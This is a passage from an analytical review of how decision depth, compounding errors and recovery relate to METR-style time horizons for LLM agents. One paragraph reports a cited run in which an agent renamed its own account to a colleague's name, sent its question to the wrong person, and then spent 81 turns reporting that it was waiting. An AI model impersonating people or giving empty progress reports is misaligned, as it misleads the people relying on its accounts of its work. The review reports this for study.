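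Writing a full plan doesn't require deep lookahead, however, because the model writes one sequence of calls and doesn't have to compare it with any other. A model that makes one call at a time may also have a good idea of its later calls already. The experiment varies how early the model commits to its later calls and how often it looks at the results. FLARE, by contrast, compares several possible futures before each step, which may be why it gave consistent gains on similar questions.

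Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined questions with fairly stable tools, where most of the plan follows from the question. In tasks such as tracing an unfamiliar software fault, the next useful action often depends on what the last one revealed, so a plan written at the start would soon be out of date.

### Is shallow search good enough?

In the database tasks, looking two or three steps ahead instead of one improved every model's average accuracy, so the models' own scores clearly left out useful information. In the tool-calling tasks, neither a longer plan nor more frequent feedback made a consistent difference, which suggests that most of the errors had other causes.

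Four-in-a-row is harder to judge because the win rates compare the models only with each other. Without a comparison against perfect play, we can't tell how many games the shallow choices lost. Judging each first move by the resulting position is a lookahead of depth 1 followed by a value estimate. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often, so a better estimate helped even where extra depth did not. But four-in-a-row may well contain traps like those in chess, and a depth-1 player would fall into any that its estimate did not account for.

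Chen and colleagues also suggest that ignoring deep lines may be sensible if the model often loses track of the board a few moves ahead. This would fit Jiang and colleagues' earlier finding that a planner with an inaccurate model does better with a shorter horizon. If so, models that track the board more reliably should start to use their deeper lines. The fitted values of w are only weak evidence for this. They were above zero for two of the more capable models in the study, but GPT-OSS-120B had a lower value at high effort than at medium effort, even though it played better at high effort.

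All of these language models are well behind today's best, so the exact depths are probably out of date. Repeating the four-in-a-row study on the leading models would be difficult for outsiders, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that returned only summaries of their models' reasoning in that study. Even a complete record would show only the lookahead that a model writes down. Leela's network represents moves several plies ahead without writing anything, and a language model might do the same in its activations.

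## Decision depth and human completion time in language-model agent tasks

AI agents now complete software tasks that take a skilled person days, but the language models whose written reasoning researchers could read rarely planned more than a few moves ahead. One possible explanation is that a task can take a person a long time without containing a long chain of dependent decisions. Decision depth is the number of choices in a task that depend on one another and affect the outcome. The best-known measure of task length, the evaluation group METR's time horizon, uses human working time, and there is no established way to convert that into decision depth.

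### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in a paper by Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The calculation works as follows:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.
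2. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length, t.
4. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which this curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of t, which simplifies to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}} .$$

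Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the agent succeeds on 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. These values are close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings of the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do everything a person does in two hours.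 The human times are those of people new to the project, who usually need longer than someone who already knows the code.

On tasks as long as its horizon, a model succeeds about half the time overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

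Recent horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In a review of its own statistics, METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

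METR has since published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

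The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a consistent error as large as the usual spread between people.

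### Why human time is a poor count of decisions

METR attributes much of the agents' speed to their taking fewer actions than people do. An agent has less to look up, and it can often write code in one pass that a person would write and correct in stages. A task that takes a person hundreds of small steps may therefore have a nominal horizon of a few dozen steps for an agent.

METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they contain many separate pieces. By its rules, 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could solve them in parallel. The parts of a long task must therefore depend on one another, but this is a much weaker requirement than a long chain of decisions. For example, someone assembling a wardrobe from instructions has to do the steps in order but has almost nothing to decide.

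Two hypothetical tasks each take a person eight hours. In the first, a programmer replaces an outdated library in 96 places in a program. Each replacement takes five minutes and follows a rule in the documentation, and each part has to work before the programmer can test the next. In the second, a programmer finds out why a payroll program occasionally gets a total wrong. This takes four two-hour tests, and each result determines which tests are worth running next.

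| | Library upgrade | Payroll fault |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Steps that have to go right | 96 | 4 |
| Decision depth | about 0 | 4 |
| Success rate per step that gives 62% overall | 99.5% | 88.7% |

An agent could have the same success rate on the upgrade and the search for the payroll fault, so METR's method would rate them as equally hard. But the agent could reduce the upgrade to a handful of actions by writing a short script that makes all 96 replacements at once. The search can't be shortened this way, because the agent needs the result of the second test to choose the third sensibly.

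Even the payroll task may not need four steps of lookahead. If the agent always picks the test that rules out the most causes, it looks only one step ahead. It would need to look further if, for example, the most informative first test overwrote data that a later test required. Decision depth sets an upper limit on useful lookahead, but a task can need much less.

There is also direct evidence that difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with human completion time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and the relationship was close to linear outside that range. Extending a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes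 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Counting actions and outside changes

Actions in a run are easy to count, but the count can be just as misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

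This is a single run, chosen as an illustration, so the ratio of two to 98 can't be generalised to other agents. It does show why Wang, Wen and colleagues separate a task's required horizon from the realised horizon of a particular run. Repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80, so measuring tasks by the length of failed runs would make a simple task look long.

The number of changes an agent makes to its environment is also a poor measure of how many decisions it makes. An agent may have to consider the contents of ten files before it edits one line, while a single decision to run a script can alter a thousand files.

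The main part of the study covers 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Anthropic's Claude annotated each run, looking for the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. Most of the faults were wrong decisions or invented facts about the task. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence.

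A few early choices may therefore decide many outcomes. But the annotator was told to record the earliest fault, which biases the result towards the start, and when an agent flounders after a mistake, the extra steps make the mistake look earlier still. The runs were also short, with a median of 33 steps in one group and nine in another. Some failures had nothing to do with length, such as those in 26 of the 58 runs in one source collection, where the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent.

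### Lengthening tasks on purpose

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a better experiment, which varies task length across more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The paper defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest useful actions with which an optimal policy can complete it. Finding and buying a pair of headphones online, for instance, takes eight. Unlike the length of a run, this number doesn't depend on how efficiently the agent acts.

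They also define compositional depth, the largest number of decision points along any path through the task. A fixed sequence of steps has depth 1. A task in which the agent checks a condition, carries out one of two plans and merges the results has depth 3. Of all the measures, this one is in theory the closest to decision depth.

In the web and robot settings, the benchmark joins several independent tasks and counts each one as another level of depth. METR would call the result a bundle. In the operating-system tasks, each new level typically adds one or two permission checks, which an agent can't skip but which hardly count as choices. The benchmark therefore shows what happens when agents have more to do and keep track of, but provides little evidence about longer chains of linked decisions.

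Performance dropped sharply as tasks got longer, but the length at which it dropped varied widely between settings. A simulated robot could reliably move a single block but fail completely at three moves in a row, while web agents handled similar numbers of steps. This suggests that the step count isn't what makes a task hard.

Wang, Bai and colleagues also found that planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, made up a larger share of failures as tasks got longer. But their "planning errors" include many that better lookahead wouldn't fix. In one example, an agent looking for the most popular answer on a web page never changed the sorting from "New" to "Top". It only needed to know the next click. An AI judge classified the failures, and it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 40 runs, though the experts agreed with each other only moderately.

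### Steps where another action would have changed the outcome

The most direct way to test whether a decision matters is to change it and see what follows. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, using failed runs by an 8-billion-parameter agent. At each step, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposed five alternative actions and scored them along with the original. Where the original scored below 0.45 and an alternative above 0.65, the researchers substituted the alternative and let the small agent continue on its own. If it then completed the task, they counted the step as critical.

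Training on these critical steps corrected the agent at only 16% of the steps in its runs. Its accuracy on GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, rose 37% in relative terms to 49.5%, about the same as GPT-4.1. Training on every step did at least five percentage points worse.

In a 30-step run, 16% would be about five steps. This doesn't give the task a decision depth of five, because changing any one of those steps rescued the run without changes to the others. They may be five separate chances to recover. If the decisions depended on each other, changing one step would achieve nothing unless the agent also changed another.

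The procedure is very close to one-step lookahead with the agent's own policy as the rollout policy. It turned many failed runs into successes, which suggests that the agent often failed because of one bad choice it could have recognised without deep search. But the alternatives came from a stronger model, which may have contributed knowledge the small agent lacked.

The 16% figure could also be too high or too low. An agent's runs vary by chance, so some continuations would have succeeded even with the original action, but the check reruns only the alternatives. The check also misses any step where a better action existed but the small agent was too weak to use it. The sample excludes successful runs, where the agent got its critical decisions right.

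### Errors that build up without any planning

The simplest explanation of failure on long tasks doesn't involve lookahead. Suppose a task has n steps that must all go right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability $p^n$.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
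| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

Cutting a model's error rate to a tenth lets it manage tasks about ten times as long. Time horizons could therefore grow exponentially just because error rates were falling exponentially, even if models looked no further ahead than before.

In a 2025 essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's data, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If the risk of a fatal error is the same in every minute, success falls as

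$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

so each additional h hours halves it, as with a radioactive substance. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on a quarter of 24-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 0.32 × 12, or about 3.9 hours. Ord found that this simple curve fitted the early results for AI agents fairly well. The success of the human testers fell more slowly, perhaps because people are better at correcting their mistakes.

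METR's fit for Opus 4.6 gives an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, well short of the 3.9 hours the half-life would imply. But the logistic curve is very sensitive to unexpected failures on easy tasks. When METR counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, closer to the 2.9 hours the half-life would then imply. METR also tried a Weibull survival curve, a more flexible version of Ord's that lets the risk of failure rise or fall during a task. It predicted held-out results about as well as most of the logistic curves, so the comparison doesn't establish which type of curve is right.

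GPT-5's results on individual tasks are a bigger problem for the half-life model. With a half-life of 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 should succeed in 63% of attempts at a 90-minute task and 40% of attempts at a three-hour one. For a task in this range, six attempts should all succeed at most 7% of the time and all fail at most 5% of the time. METR saw each of these outcomes on about a third of the tasks. Most of these tasks evidently contain something that GPT-5 either reliably can or reliably can't do.

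Giving every task its own error rate could preserve the half-life model. Average success over many tasks might still fall smoothly, but human completion time would no longer explain why the agent fails on one three-hour task and succeeds on another. Fithian's flat success rate between 2 and 30 minutes also suggests that completion time does not explain failures well, since a constant risk per minute should make the longer tasks noticeably harder.

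The timing of errors is less decisive. If errors occurred at a constant rate and a system succeeded half the time, the median first error in its failed runs would come 42% of the way through. For the median to come at 18%, as Wang, Wen and colleagues found, the success rate would have to be only 2% or 3%. But their figure is biased towards early errors, for the reasons given above, so it is weak evidence against a constant rate.

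Errors can accumulate even when there is nothing to plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then told them at every turn which words to look up and add to a running total. The models had all the knowledge and the whole plan, but even those that were almost perfect at the start became less accurate as the turns went by. One cause was that models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, while models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. When accuracy declines over turns in this way, p isn't constant, and success falls faster than $p^n$.

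### What recovery changes

Recovery works in the opposite direction. If the agent makes an error with probability e at each step but notices and repairs a share r of its errors, its chance of completing n steps is

$$\big(1 - e(1-r)\big)^n .$$

With a 1% error rate per step and no repairs, the agent completes 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it completes them 37% of the time. If it repairs every error, the task's length no longer affects success, and the agent just needs a few more steps. Success therefore depends on how often the agent makes a mistake that it can't undo or doesn't notice.

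In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, an agent or tool flagged something wrong 31% of the time, but no response removed the error. This is partly a result of studying only failures, because a run that repaired its error would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Going back to an earlier state would have been enough to fix the error in only 35 of the 95 runs, which may be the more useful finding. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

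The harness, the software that runs a model's tools, stores its notes and handles retries, can also catch errors. In their survey *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. If part of an agent's time horizon comes from the harness, a longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean the network plans further ahead.

### The case that long tasks need planning

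METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The agent has to form a theory of the fault, choose what to try and revise that theory, so the work can't be described well as a list of independent steps.

A task that takes a person many hours may not require deep lookahead. The agent can't compare ways of fixing problems it hasn't discovered, so it spends much of its time reacting. Looking ahead matters when a choice restricts later options. A quick patch may pass today's test but make the next three changes harder, in which case passing the test is a deceptive reward. A database layout chosen in the first hour may cause trouble in the thirtieth. An experienced engineer often avoids such mistakes without tracing the consequences, because she has seen similar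 layouts go wrong. In reinforcement learning terms, she has a good value estimate, so a shallow comparison is enough. The case for working through the consequences is much stronger for unfamiliar designs, where no one has that experience.

Web agents provide some evidence that explicit plans help. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of their runs on a web benchmark, often repeating the same useless actions. Dividing the task into subgoals while the agent worked raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points. The success rate of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, rose from 6.4% to 43.0% after training with extra rewards for reaching milestones.

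They see these failures as a breakdown of planning. But following a list of subgoals doesn't involve comparing possible futures, and neither does following the full plans in the experiments by Otani and colleagues. The list may help mostly by reminding the agent what it has finished and what remains. The milestone rewards are a form of reward shaping, so the smaller model's gains may only mean that a good policy became easier to learn.

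Messy goals are a separate difficulty. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. They also did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. The November update added tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and the models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

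The gap may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. The METR-style horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam extrapolated the horizons from a different capability index instead of using METR's own measurements of these models, and because the two companies' tasks differ from METR's. Still, measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

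Messy tasks don't necessarily require deep planning, though. An agent may fail at real office work because nobody told it what the client cares about, or because it can't tell a useful evaluation from a useless one. More lookahead wouldn't supply the missing information, and an agent with bad judgment would just find more plans that it wrongly rates highly.

The steps of very long projects may also depend less on each other than those of shorter ones. Cotra wonders whether the idea of a time horizon starts to break down for tasks that take several weeks of full-time work. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split up, whereas companies routinely divide a project of several months among teams that settle a few shared decisions and then work mostly apart. If the steps of long projects are less dependent, decision depth grows more slowly than human time, and going from a week to a month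 could be easier than one would expect from the number of hours. But the shared decisions have late consequences, and getting them wrong can ruin months of work.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes without written reasoning, compared with about a working week in METR's tests. The two sets of tasks differ, and the model scored near the ceiling on the shorter ones. Even so, its ability to complete week-long tasks seems to come mostly from its written reasoning, its tools and the feedback it gets along the way, rather than from work inside the network.

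### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Researchers could build sets of tasks that, like the library upgrade and the payroll fault, take people the same time but differ in their number of routine steps and linked choices. If errors per step are the main problem, adding routine steps should lower an agent's success rate and adding linked choices should have little effect. If planning is the main problem, the reverse should hold. All the tasks would need the same tools and the same kind of feedback, because a compiler that catches every slip would hide the effect of adding routine steps.

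Another option is to give the agent a correct plan for an ordinary long task, as Sinha and colleagues did for a very simple task. If the agent still failed about as often, the problem would be execution. A large improvement would be harder to interpret because a plan also contains knowledge, so one would have to check whether the agent could have worked out the same plan with more time.

The most informative experiment would extend the method of Li and colleagues. At each step of a run, successful or not, researchers would let the agent continue many times after its original action and many times after each alternative. The success rates would estimate the action values of the effective-horizon theory, with the agent's own policy in place of random play, and the gaps between them would show which steps matter and by how much. If the best action at every critical step also had the highest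 value, one step of lookahead would be enough for that task and that agent. If some actions raised the success rate only when followed by a particular later action that the agent rarely chose otherwise, the task would need deeper lookahead, and the number of actions that had to change together would show how deep.

This would take a lot of computation. For a run of 50 steps, continuing the original action and five alternatives 20 times each at every step takes 6,000 further runs. Twenty continuations are only just enough to tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one. Testing changes to two steps at once would take more than 600,000 runs. For tasks that take an agent hours, researchers would have to test a few promising steps and estimate the rest. They would also need environments they can restore to an earlier state, which is easy for a code repository but impossible for a conversation with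 a customer.
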